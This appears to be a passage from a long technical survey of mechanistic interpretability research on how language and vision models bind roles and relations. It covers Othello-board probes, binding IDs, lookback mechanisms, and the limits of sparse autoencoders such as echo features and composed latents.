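The experiment is similar to Gareth Evans's test of whether someone who has learned "z is F" also understands "z is G". But the pairs were new only to DISCOVER, because the networks' own training had included every kind of pair. The results therefore don't show that a network can handle a combination that was absent from its training.

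Networks often fail when a familiar word appears in a new role. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop a systematic code only for combinations that appear in its training. For example, the word embeddings for "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" may be systematically related, but a model that never saw "queen" in training would have no useful embedding for it.

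### Squares and colours in an Othello network

DISCOVER tests for shared parts by reconstructing vectors. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) instead starts from linear probes that already worked and tests whether the probes' directions have parts in common. It studies a transformer trained on 20 million Othello games. The transformer receives only a list of moves and predicts which moves are legal next.

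Each of the 64 squares has one of three states, which the researchers call "colours": empty, holding a piece of the player whose turn it is, or holding an opponent's piece. Linear probes therefore use 64 × 3 = 192 directions to read the board, with 99% accuracy. Each direction has 512 numbers, for a total of 98,304.

The alternative probe learns one vector for each square, one for each colour, and a linear map from the activation vector to a table, B. Its score for colour c on square s is

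score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c,

where rₛ is the vector for the square and f_c the vector for the colour. The squares are the roles and the colours are the fillers. With 52 numbers per square and two per colour, this probe also reached 99% accuracy, using 56,582 numbers, or 58% as many as the linear probes.

With 64 numbers per square, every square could have its own dimension, and the probe would just be the linear probes in another form. Lee and colleagues show that this happens, so they use the 52-number version for most of their analyses.

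Much of the saving comes from removing a redundant direction for each square, not from shared structure. Lee and colleagues explain that only the differences between a square's three scores matter, so two directions per square are enough. Linear probes reduced in this way would need 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 numbers, and the 52-number probe is only about 14% smaller. Lee and colleagues also tried a version with separate vectors for rows and columns. It uses 65,670 numbers, slightly more than the reduced linear probes, and it too has enough dimensions to reproduce them.

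The researchers also compressed the 192 directions with singular value decomposition, which ignores the division into squares and colours. The compressed directions were only 85% accurate at about the same size as the 52-number probe. They conclude that their probe captures more than general redundancy in the directions. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because the decomposition approximated the weights of already trained probes, while the 52-number probe was trained directly on labelled boards. A linear probe of the same size, trained on the same labels, would be a fairer comparison.

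The next experiment tested whether the network uses these directions. It changed a square's colour by replacing the old colour's vector with the new one in that square's term and converting the difference back into a change in the activation vector. In 1,000 test cases, the network's predicted moves matched the legal moves on the altered board with almost no errors, even when several squares changed at once. Interventions with the ordinary linear probes worked about as well. The network clearly uses this information, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer the version with shared parts.

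A control experiment shows that the new probe's high accuracy does not rule out a separate role-filler feature for each combination of square and colour. The researchers gave every combination its own random vector and represented each board as the sum of the 64 vectors that applied. The probe still read the boards with 99% accuracy, although this code consisted entirely of separate features.

The evidence for shared structure comes from the square vectors. In the Othello network, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours in vector space were adjacent to it on the board, a higher share than in the random code or a second control. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the random code. That 24% must come from the probe's design and from patterns in real games, because the random vectors contained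 no information about the board's layout. The rest of the effect suggests that the relationships between the network's own directions reflect the layout.

Lee and colleagues found that the network's 192 directions can be rebuilt almost exactly from a smaller set of parts. They don't claim that the network has separate representations of squares and colours or that it computes tensor products. As with DISCOVER, the researchers had to know the roles and fillers in advance.

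## Relations held between tokens: differences, identifiers and pointers

A transformer can store a relation across the vectors of different tokens instead of in a single vector. In "the dot is on the square", the link between the two objects could be a match between the vectors at "dot" and "square". Wattenberg and Viégas list several such codes. The relation can be the difference between two vectors, an identifier that two tokens share, or a pointer in one token to another token's position.

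### Distances between words

A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "cats chase dogs", both nouns depend on the verb, so each is one step from "chase" and two steps from the other noun. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning reported that these distances can be recovered from BERT's vectors. Their structural probe is a matrix M, the same for every sentence, such that

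‖Mtᵢ − Mtⱼ‖² ≈ the number of steps between words i and j,

where tᵢ and tⱼ are the two words' vectors in a middle layer.

Squaring the distance makes sense if each link in the tree has its own direction, at right angles to the others. Suppose M maps "chase" to (0, 0), "cats" to (1, 0) and "dogs" to (0, 1). The distance between "cats" and "dogs" is √2, and its square is 2, the number of steps between them in the tree. Neither noun's vector contains this number. If we added (5, 5) to all three vectors, each would change, but the distances would stay the same.

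However, distances can't distinguish "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs", because in both sentences the verb is one step from each noun and the nouns are two steps apart. The vector differences between the words could distinguish them. Wattenberg and Viégas mention one possible explanation for the probe's success, which is that each type of grammatical link has its own direction. If subjects lie at (1, 0) from the verb and objects at (0, 1), reversing the sentence swaps the positions of the two nouns.

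### Linear relational embedding

A fixed difference can't express every relation. If Paris + b = France and Lyon + b = France, then Paris and Lyon must have the same vector. Symmetric relations are also a problem, because if x + b = y and y + b = x, then b is zero and x equals y. Linear relational embedding, which Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2001, adds a matrix:

tᵢ ≈ Atⱼ + b

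A and b depend only on the relation. A can discard the numbers in which Paris and Lyon differ. It can also swap the two numbers in a vector, which turns dot = (1, 0) into square = (0, 1) and vice versa.

Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether functions of this form could reproduce how a language model gets from a subject to an answer. Their method matched the model's answers better than the other linear approximations they tried, for every type of relation. Versions without the matrix or without b did badly. For some relations, such as a company and its CEO, the model's answers differed from the linear prediction, which suggests a non-linear computation.

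Later results are similarly mixed. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that the matrix works nearly as well without b for relations between forms of a word, but it tested only GPT-J and Llama-7B. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear maps from subjects to answers and tested them on new subjects. A map scored 1 if it ranked the correct answer first, 1/2 if it ranked it second, and so on. At the best layer, the average score was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films, both far above chance for a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

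The models learned all of these relations in training. The answer to "is standing on", however, changes from scene to scene. With a fixed A and b, the same vector for the dot always gives the same answer, so the formula can only work if the context has already changed the dot's vector. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* also proposes that a subject's vector contains linearly decodable answers to questions about it. If so, a probe on one token could find the answer, and the relation would not be held between tokens.

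### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied relations that a model can learn only from the current text. In one prompt, they told the model that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model must link Bob to Thailand rather than France.

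They propose that the model adds a binding ID to each vector. For the k-th pair,

vector at the person = person + pₖ
vector at the country = country + cₖ.

The vectors pₖ and cₖ don't depend on which person or country is involved. To answer the question, the model looks for the country whose ID matches the person's.

Feng and Steinhardt first tested whether each token's vectors contain only its own content and an ID. They ran LLaMA-30B on a second prompt with other people and countries, then copied the vectors at that prompt's first country over those at France in the first prompt, leaving the other tokens' vectors unchanged. The model then answered questions about Alice with the new country's capital. When they replaced the vectors at both Alice and France, the model gave the new country's capital for the new person, and it assigned roughly equal probabilities to all the answers when asked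 about Alice.

Feng and Steinhardt next changed the apparent positions of the tokens. In LLaMA, position affects the attention scores at every layer but is not added to the residual stream, so researchers can change a token's apparent position without changing its vector. Swapping the positions of the two people had almost no effect on the answers. Swapping the countries had a small effect, which they attribute to a general preference for countries that appear later.

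In the most direct test, the researchers changed the IDs themselves. Over 500 samples, they averaged the vectors of countries in second place and subtracted the average for countries in first place. The countries' identities cancel out, which leaves an estimate of c₂ − c₁. To swap two countries' IDs, they added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's. They did the same for the people. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answers, after a correction for its general preferences.

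| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Same changes to both, with random vectors of equal length | 0.97 | 1.00 |

After one exchange, the model answers that Alice lives in Bangkok. After both, the IDs of Alice and France match again, although both have changed. This is strong causal evidence for the proposed code, at least in short, regular texts.

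The IDs also transferred between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs with ones estimated from different prompts. Accuracy was 0.88 with IDs from the same task, 0.71 with IDs from texts about coloured shapes, and 0.31, about chance, with random vectors. The researchers found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, and the interventions worked better in larger models.

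The binding ID mechanism isn't universal. In one multiple-choice task, an instruction-tuned model was given a list that paired letters with the options "Positive" and "Negative". The researchers replaced the vectors at the end of each option with those from a list where the letters were swapped. This almost completely changed which letter the model chose, although the option and its place in the list were the same. Under the binding ID account, the choice should not have changed. The model had apparently stored the letter in the option's vector, so the relation was held within a single token.

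### An identifier has no content to label

Binding IDs can distinguish text descriptions of the earlier pictures with two pairs. Text A is "The dot is on the square. The triangle is on the circle." Text B swaps the square and the circle. Suppose the first pair has the ID (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1).

| Token | ID in text A | ID in text B |
|---|---|---|
| dot | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| square | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
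| triangle | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| circle | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The inner product of the dot's and square's IDs is 1 in text A and 0 in text B. Adding (−1, 1) to the square's ID and (1, −1) to the circle's turns A into B, just as the intervention on countries moved Alice to Bangkok. The ID serves the same purpose as the third factor that a tensor product code needs for two towers.

We can't tell from (1, 0) alone what the dot is standing on. If we swapped (1, 0) and (0, 1) throughout text A, every match would remain, as in the experiment that swapped both sets of IDs. Feng and Steinhardt also found that in LLaMA-13B, weighted combinations of IDs often worked as IDs, as long as the two pairs' IDs were far enough apart. The ID values can therefore change without changing the relation.

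Feng and Steinhardt estimated their IDs from first and second pairs, so someone labelling features might still describe one ID as "belongs to the second pair mentioned". This label would be accurate for their texts, but it would fit the triangle in text A whether the triangle was on a circle or a square. The relation appears only when we compare labels across tokens. Wattenberg and Viégas add that the IDs could in principle be effectively random for each text, in which case even this description would fail and a sparse dictionary might find nothing useful.

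Researchers can still decode the relation by comparing tokens. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a matrix that gives nearly equal results when multiplied by the vectors of two tokens that belong together. In 2024, Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt introduced propositional probes, which combine this kind of comparison with ordinary probes for each token's content. These probes output statements such as lives(Alice, France) instead of a list of features.

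A shared ID does not encode the direction of a relation. The two objects can share an ID in both "The dot is on the square" and "The square is on the dot", so the model also needs to record which object is on top. Separate ID vectors for the two roles, like pₖ and cₖ, could do this. The experiment above doesn't test this possibility, because its people and countries can't exchange roles.

### Pointers to a position

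*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) investigated how Llama-7B retrieves the object linked to a given box. Each prompt described seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and ended with an incomplete sentence such as "Box F contains the". The model completed 66% of the prompts correctly, compared with the 14% expected from guessing among the boxes.

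The researchers found 72 attention heads responsible by replacing the information on individual paths through the model with information from an unrelated prompt. When they replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, the model still got 66% right. When they kept randomly chosen sets of 72 heads instead, it got almost none right.

The researchers used pairs of prompts to find out what these heads transmit. In a simplified version, the first prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The second puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and asks about Box C. They copied the output of selected heads from the second run into the first. The model should then answer "computer" if those heads transmit the object, or "cross" if they transmit its position, because the cross is the third object in the first prompt.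 "Cross" is not the correct answer to either prompt.

The first group of attention heads in the circuit mostly attends to tokens in its own part of the text, but the researchers couldn't establish what it transmits. The second group, at the box label in the question, detects the position of the correct object, and the third brings this position to the last token. About 70% of the heads in these two middle groups transmit position. The final group uses the position to attend to the object and copy its identity.

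An identifier that records a pair's place in the list would reconcile this result with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that a token's position hardly matters. Feng and Steinhardt moved tokens after the model had computed their vectors, when an ID meaning "second pair" could already be part of them. Prakash and colleagues instead changed what the model retrieved, and they also have early evidence that the position is relative to the list of boxes, not to the whole prompt.

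### Lookbacks

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found such identifiers, called ordering IDs, in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model must then say what one of the characters believes a container holds.

The researchers call the mechanism a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two places, as an address at an earlier token and a pointer at a later one. The earlier token also holds a payload, the information the model will need. The pointer forms a query and the address forms a key, so the later token attends to the earlier one and retrieves the payload. Answering the question takes two lookbacks. The first uses the ordering IDs of the character and the container to find whether the answer is the first or the second drink, and the second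 lookback retrieves the drink itself.

The researchers separated these steps by copying the last token's vector from another story into the original. The other story had new drinks and introduced the characters and containers in the opposite order. Its answer was "tea", while the original answer was "coffee". When the researchers copied the vector at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, so the vector contained a pointer to the first drink. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the vector by then contained the drink itself.

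A further experiment shows that information can depend on a match between two places. Some stories stated whether one character could see what the other did. The researchers copied vectors from a story where Bob could see Carla into one where he couldn't, and checked whether the answer about Bob changed from "unknown" to the drink.

| Vectors copied | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
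| At the sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| At the question and answer | after 31 |
| At both | from 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, the two changes worked only when made together. Prakash and colleagues think this is because changing only one place leaves the pointer and the address mismatched. This is some of the best evidence that a relation can be missing from either place alone, but each experiment used just 80 simple stories with two characters, all of which the model had answered correctly.

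### Longer lists

With only two or three pairs, a model can mostly rely on their position ("first", "second", "third"). Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (*Mixing Mechanisms*, 2025) studied lists of up to 20 groups in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They found that position was unreliable in the middle of long lists, where the models also used two other kinds of information.

In an example with four groups, the original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. The second text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the last token's vector from the second run into the original run, at a layer where the vector contains the information for finding the answer but not yet the answer itself.

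| What the copied vector contains | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| Position: the second group | jam |
| Lexical information: the queried word "Ann" | ale |
| Direct pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

With 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer at the start and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from nearby groups. If neighbouring groups have similar IDs, this fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that models confuse IDs that are close together.

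The other information the model used depended on the question. To answer "What does Tim love?", the model can look for the token that has received information about Tim. This doesn't work for "Who loves tea?", because "Tim" comes before "tea" and attention can't move information about tea back to "Tim". The model needs a direct pointer to "Tim" instead.

A direct pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" would have the same effect in the table, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran another test. They changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original text. Copying the vector at the usual layer did not produce "cod", as we would expect if the vector held a pointer, because the original text had no "cod" to point to. Copying it one layer later did produce "cod", because by then the vector contained the answer.

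The researchers also built a formula that combines the three kinds of information. On one task with Gemma 2 2B, it predicted the model's answer probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that assigned all the probability to the group at the copied position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 from treating all 20 groups as equally likely. That score understates how well position predicts the answer, because the formula gave no probability to neighbouring groups. A position-only formula that could spread probability over those groups scored about 0.76. Removing position from the full formula lowered its score to 0.67, so the model still relies on position.

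Long texts make the problem worse. With about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, positional information nearly disappeared in the first half of the list, except at the first group. Lexical information also became less influential overall. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) recovers a subspace for each of the positional and lexical signals in attention's comparison of queries with keys. Like query-key attributions, the result describes which pairs of tokens will match.

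### Changing facts and crowded tokens

The boxes in these experiments kept their contents. If someone moves the apple from Box F to Box Q, the model has to replace the old link with a new one. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, identified a small circuit of attention heads that transmits binding information and uses the updated link when the prompt asks about the object. The circuit supports this behaviour in both Gemma and Llama models. In Gemma, the binding information is clear in both queries and keys, whereas in Llama it is mainly in the keys. A method that works for one model family may therefore miss part of the mechanism in another.

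*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-70B and found that the final token's vector did not consistently encode the overall state of the boxes. The model could still have the information if it keeps the separate changes at earlier tokens and combines them only when a question requires it. In that case, no single vector would contain the current arrangement for a probe to find.

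Models sometimes also have to store several bindings at one token. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that one token's vector can contain information about more than one entity, and that part of the vector serves as a slot for the previous entity. The non-frontier models in the study struggled with a task that the researchers expect to require several bindings at a single token. Newer frontier models could do the task, and may either use the previous-entity slot better or have another mechanism that avoids its limits.

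### Position identifiers in pictures

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that vision-language models use an object's location in the picture as its identifier. One group of attention heads computes the position ID of the relevant object, and another uses that ID to retrieve the object's features. If a picture shows a red circle and a blue square, "red" and "circle" have the same position ID, so the model can answer that the circle is red.

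Unlike the IDs in text, a position ID can have a meaningful name, such as "upper left". The name still isn't enough for the dot-and-square scene, because finding what is on top means comparing two position IDs. In pictures A and B, the position IDs link each object to its own features, but the model has to work out from the layout which two objects form a tower.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces the information about order to two sources. The main one is the vision encoder, which processes the picture before the language model receives it. A weaker signal forms inside the language model. Amplifying these signals corrected binding errors on natural images, so in those cases the activations must already have contained usable information about the arrangement, but the signal was too weak to determine the answer.

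## Sparse dictionaries and concept readouts

If a network uses roles or identifiers to store arrangements, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) will still return a list of directions from its dictionary, and researchers must work out what those directions represent. Many papers call a dictionary entry a latent, meaning a direction together with the unit that computes its strength. The term distinguishes what the autoencoder has learned from the features the network represents.

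Wattenberg and Viégas predicted several problems with this method. They derived their predictions from idealised codes and regard them as conjectures, so the derivations below show only what could happen in a trained network.

### Echo features

Suppose a network uses an additive matrix code, z = x + Ay, where x represents the object on top, y represents the object underneath, and A is a fixed matrix. There are m concepts, whose directions v₁, …, vₘ are nearly orthogonal. Each concept is present in x with probability 1/m and, independently, in y with the same probability, so x and y each have one active concept on average.

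If A is a random orthogonal matrix, the directions Av₁, …, Avₘ will probably be nearly orthogonal to one another and to the original directions. Then z is a sparse sum of 2m directions, with about two active at a time. SAEs work well on this kind of data, so a good one should find all 2m directions. For 1,000 kinds of object, it would learn 2,000 latents.

Wattenberg and Viégas call v and Av echo features because they stand for one concept in two roles. In the dot-and-square example, they are "dot on top" and "dot underneath". But a person or language model that labels latents from example pictures might call both of them "dot", since every example contains one. The explanation would then be "dot, square" for both scenes, even though different latents were active. Longer lists produce more echoes, with 3m directions for three objects.

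The prediction depends on A. If A left every vector unchanged, z would be x + y and there would be only m directions to find. If A changed each vector only slightly, v and Av would be nearly parallel, and an SAE might merge them.

Wattenberg and Viégas suggest testing for echoes by looking for a single linear transformation that pairs up many redundant latents. The number of pairs matters because, in a space of n dimensions, some matrix maps any n linearly independent directions onto any n others. In 1,000 dimensions, a perfect fit to 1,000 such pairs would therefore not be evidence of echoes. A better test is whether the matrix predicts the partners of latents not used to fit it.

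The cited evidence is indirect. In a 2024 report by Connor Kissane and colleagues, an SAE trained on attention layer outputs seemed to find many latents for predicted next tokens, which could be echoes of the latents for the same tokens in the input. Zhang and McCoy built SAEs with one latent for each word in each role, and these reproduced sentence vectors well. But their latents came from a fitted formula, so they don't show what an SAE would find on its own.

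### Dark matter

If a network multiplies the two objects' vectors, each pair of concepts can have its own direction, which gives up to m² directions. Many of them would be hard to find. Suppose two concepts each occur in one text in 1,000, independently of each other, so that both occur in one text in a million. If an SAE needed 100 examples to learn a direction, it would need about 100,000 texts for either concept and 100 million for the pair. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring" and "architecture", which might both be common enough to find while "inspiring architecture" is too rare. They call features that are too rare to find "dark matter".

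An SAE might also miss binding IDs if they were random for each text, because it would have no recurring direction to learn. The IDs that Feng and Steinhardt studied did recur across texts, so an SAE could in principle find a direction for "second pair" in those models.

### Predicting and steering

Echo features could also make the best direction for predicting a network's behaviour differ from the best direction for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas call this a predict/control discrepancy. In their hypothetical example, a layer adds information about the previous token to each token's vector:

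tᵢ′ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁

Let v be the direction for toxic content before this layer. Suppose we train a probe on the vector of a harmless function word at the end of a prompt. If the word before it is toxic, the function word's vector contains Av but not v, so the probe learns the direction Av and may predict toxic output well.

Suppose later layers mostly use the current word, so the toxicity of the next word depends on 0.9⟨x, v⟩ + 0.1⟨x, Av⟩. If both directions are active at strength 1, the total is 1. Removing Av, the direction the probe found, lowers the total only to 0.9, while removing v lowers it to 0.1.

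Wattenberg and Viégas cite four studies in which the best vectors for prediction differed from the best vectors for steering. These results don't confirm that echoes exist, because a probe can also pick up information that correlates with the behaviour but that the network doesn't use.

### Latents for combinations

SAEs can learn a latent for a pair of features even when the network represents the two separately. Their training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises latent activity, so it favours using few latents at a time. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. An SAE could learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. It could also learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one. The reconstruction is the same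 in both cases, but the penalty favours the dictionary with nine latents.

*Tree SAE* (2026) describes a problem it calls feature composition, in which an SAE learns, for example, a "red triangle" latent instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". The paper distinguishes this from feature splitting, where an SAE learns latents for individual punctuation marks but none for punctuation in general, and from feature absorption, where a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because more specific latents activate instead.

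Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, looked for feature composition in a network that compressed four features into two numbers. Each input had one of two "colours" and one of two "shapes". The network stored the colours in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the shapes at right angles to them, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The researchers trained five SAEs on the compressed inputs. Most latents pointed between a colour and a shape, which the researchers interpreted as learning combinations. Only one of the five SAEs found any of the original features.

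In this experiment, the colour and the shape always had equal strength, so every input lay halfway between a colour's direction and a shape's. One reader pointed out in the comments that this made the combinations the natural description of the data, and one of the researchers agreed that the SAE was not really composing features in this case.

The SAEs learned combinations even more cleanly when the two strengths, a and b, varied independently between 0 and 1. Here the penalty explains the result, because it is slightly lower for combinations even though colour and shape now vary separately. Separate latents for colour and shape have a total strength of a + b, which averages 1. Latents along the diagonals describe the same input with a total strength of √2 times the larger of a and b, which averages about 0.94.

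A "red triangle" latent seems to solve the binding problem, because its name links the colour to the shape. But suppose a network represents a red triangle beside a blue square as a plain sum. Then

(red + triangle) + (blue + square) = (blue + triangle) + (red + square),

so an SAE with latents for combinations could describe the vector either way. Its description would name a pairing that the network had not stored. In a picture with a single object, this ambiguity doesn't arise, so a latent can look reliable on such pictures and still fail on a swapped pair.

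### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues looked for composite latents in language models by comparing SAEs of different sizes. For GPT-2 small, they compared a dictionary of 768 latents with one of 1,536 and found that 657 latents in the larger dictionary had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction because they carried information it had missed. The other latents in the larger dictionary overlapped with those in the smaller one, and some resembled several at once, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

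The researchers then trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the dictionary directions of the first. It expressed each of the 49,152 directions as a sum of about four meta-latents, chosen from 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents were similar to the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size.

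To check these results, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five options. Across 1,000 latents, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so a rough match in topic would often have been enough to find the right one. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Even so, the study is good evidence that many latents have parts. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is likely to give a unique and complete set of indivisible features, and they advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task.

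A meta-SAE describes each latent's direction as a sum of other directions, which works better for some codes than others. In the additive code above, a latent for "dot on square" would have the direction v_dot + Av_square. A meta-SAE could split it into "dot on top" and "square underneath", which preserves the order. If the network multiplied the object vectors instead of adding them, 100 kinds of object would give 10,000 directions, which could all be at right angles. Adding one vector for the upper object and one for the lower object would then reproduce only about 2% of the variance (199 of 10,000 dimensions). Such latents would have to be factored, much as Lee and colleagues factored the directions of their Othello probes into squares and colours. Wattenberg and Viégas hope that a method for factoring latents could simplify large feature catalogues.

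### Adding an adjective

If an SAE described a text as a bag of features, adding a compatible property to the text should add latents without removing any. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for "shovel" should remain active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tested this. In a toy model with known features, it held for sufficiently wide SAEs, where the latents active for two features together were close to the union of those active for each alone.

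The researchers then tested language models on sentences such as "This is a shovel", adding up to five adjectives before the noun. They made 200 sequences of this kind and recorded the latents active at the noun. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active without them. The share grew with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer. The main results are for a small model, Gemma 3 270M, but the trends were similar in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

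Some of the lost information had only moved away from where the researchers measured it. About 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active in an earlier layer. At the noun, about 80% of these had fallen close to zero and few were strongly negative, so the adjective seems to have removed their signal without reversing it.

Feature absorption is one possible explanation, since a latent for yellow tools could take over from a general one for tools. But the losses were similar for Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption. The researchers also think interference between directions that are not at right angles is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Position could contribute too, because each adjective moves the noun later in the sentence.

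These results are a problem for both additive codes and plain bags of features, because in both, adding a term for "yellow" should leave the term for "shovel" intact. The SAE could be responsible for these results, though, since McCoy and colleagues changed individual terms in GPT-OSS without using one.

The experiment added words rather than swapping them, so it doesn't test roles directly. But it showed that even adding a harmless adjective changes many latents, so if "the dot is on the square" and "the square is on the dot" activate different latents, that is weak evidence that any latent records the order. A useful comparison would need to show that the swap changes particular latents consistently across many objects.

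### Groups of latents that act together

Another approach is to look for groups of latents, as Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) did in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They studied questions such as "What is the capital of China?" in Gemma 2 2B. They took the five strongest latents at each token in each layer and linked latents in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt correlated above 0.9. After they removed latents that are active in many unrelated texts, the remaining latents formed separate groups. Some groups represented a concept, such as China, and others represented a relation, such as "capital city".

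The groups affected the model's answers in predictable ways. When the researchers switched off the group for China and strengthened the one for Nigeria, the model answered "Abuja" instead of "Beijing". When they also replaced the group for capitals with the one for languages, the model answered "English". The table shows how often such changes produced the intended answer.

| Task | Replace the concept | Replace the relation | Replace both |
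|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The verb tasks included finding a synonym, an antonym or the past tense. The researchers could almost never steer the model to these three relations, and most of the successes when replacing both came from asking for a verb's first letter.

The success with countries shows that a set of latents can specify a question, but specifying these questions doesn't require binding. Each has one concept and one relation, so "China" and "capital city" can only go together in one way. It would be harder to steer a model from "the dot is on the square" to "the square is on the dot", because both contain the same concepts and relation.

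In the same study, none of the groups that the researchers extracted from prompts about Spain contained a latent whose published description mentioned Spain, so searching the descriptions for "Spain" would have missed them.

The joint effect of several latents may differ from the sum of their separate effects, because later layers can make the latents reinforce or suppress one another. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes to measure this difference by keeping or removing subsets of latents.

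### Role binding in the verbalizable workspace

Some methods start from words instead of finding latents that then need labels, as an SAE does. In 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues described a "verbalizable workspace", a small part of the residual stream that researchers can read as a list of words. They used the Jacobian lens, which assigns a direction to each word in the model's vocabulary. On average, strengthening the activation along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the word. The workspace accounts for only 6–7% of the variance in the activations, but changing its concepts decisively affected the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether these concepts are bound to roles.

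*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. The first two are base models, and the third is instruction-tuned. Most of the test sentences used three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and four grammatical constructions. Each set of four sentences varied a person's role separately from their position in the sentence. The table shows one set, with the model's answers to the question "Who treated someone?"

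| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | agent | 8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | agent | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | patient | −2.38 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. They are positive when the doctor is the agent (the one who treats) and negative when the doctor is the patient (the one being treated), regardless of who comes first. The model therefore distinguishes the swapped pair in the first and last rows.

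#### Probes

The researchers took activation vectors from about three-quarters of the way through each model. To extract the workspace part of a vector, they approximated the vector as a sum of up to 16 word directions with positive strengths. They trained separate linear probes to read a person's role from the full vector, the workspace part, the remainder, and a random subspace with as many dimensions as the workspace part. The table shows the probes' accuracy at the end of the sentence; chance is 0.5.

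| Source | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Vector without the workspace part | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| Workspace part | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The workspace part did worse than the random subspace in every model, though by less than two percentage points in the two Gemma models. Removing the workspace part from the full vector reduced accuracy only slightly, so almost all the role information that a linear probe can decode is available outside the workspace. Even with more flexible probes, including one that could multiply numbers in the vector, the workspace part did no better than the random subspace.

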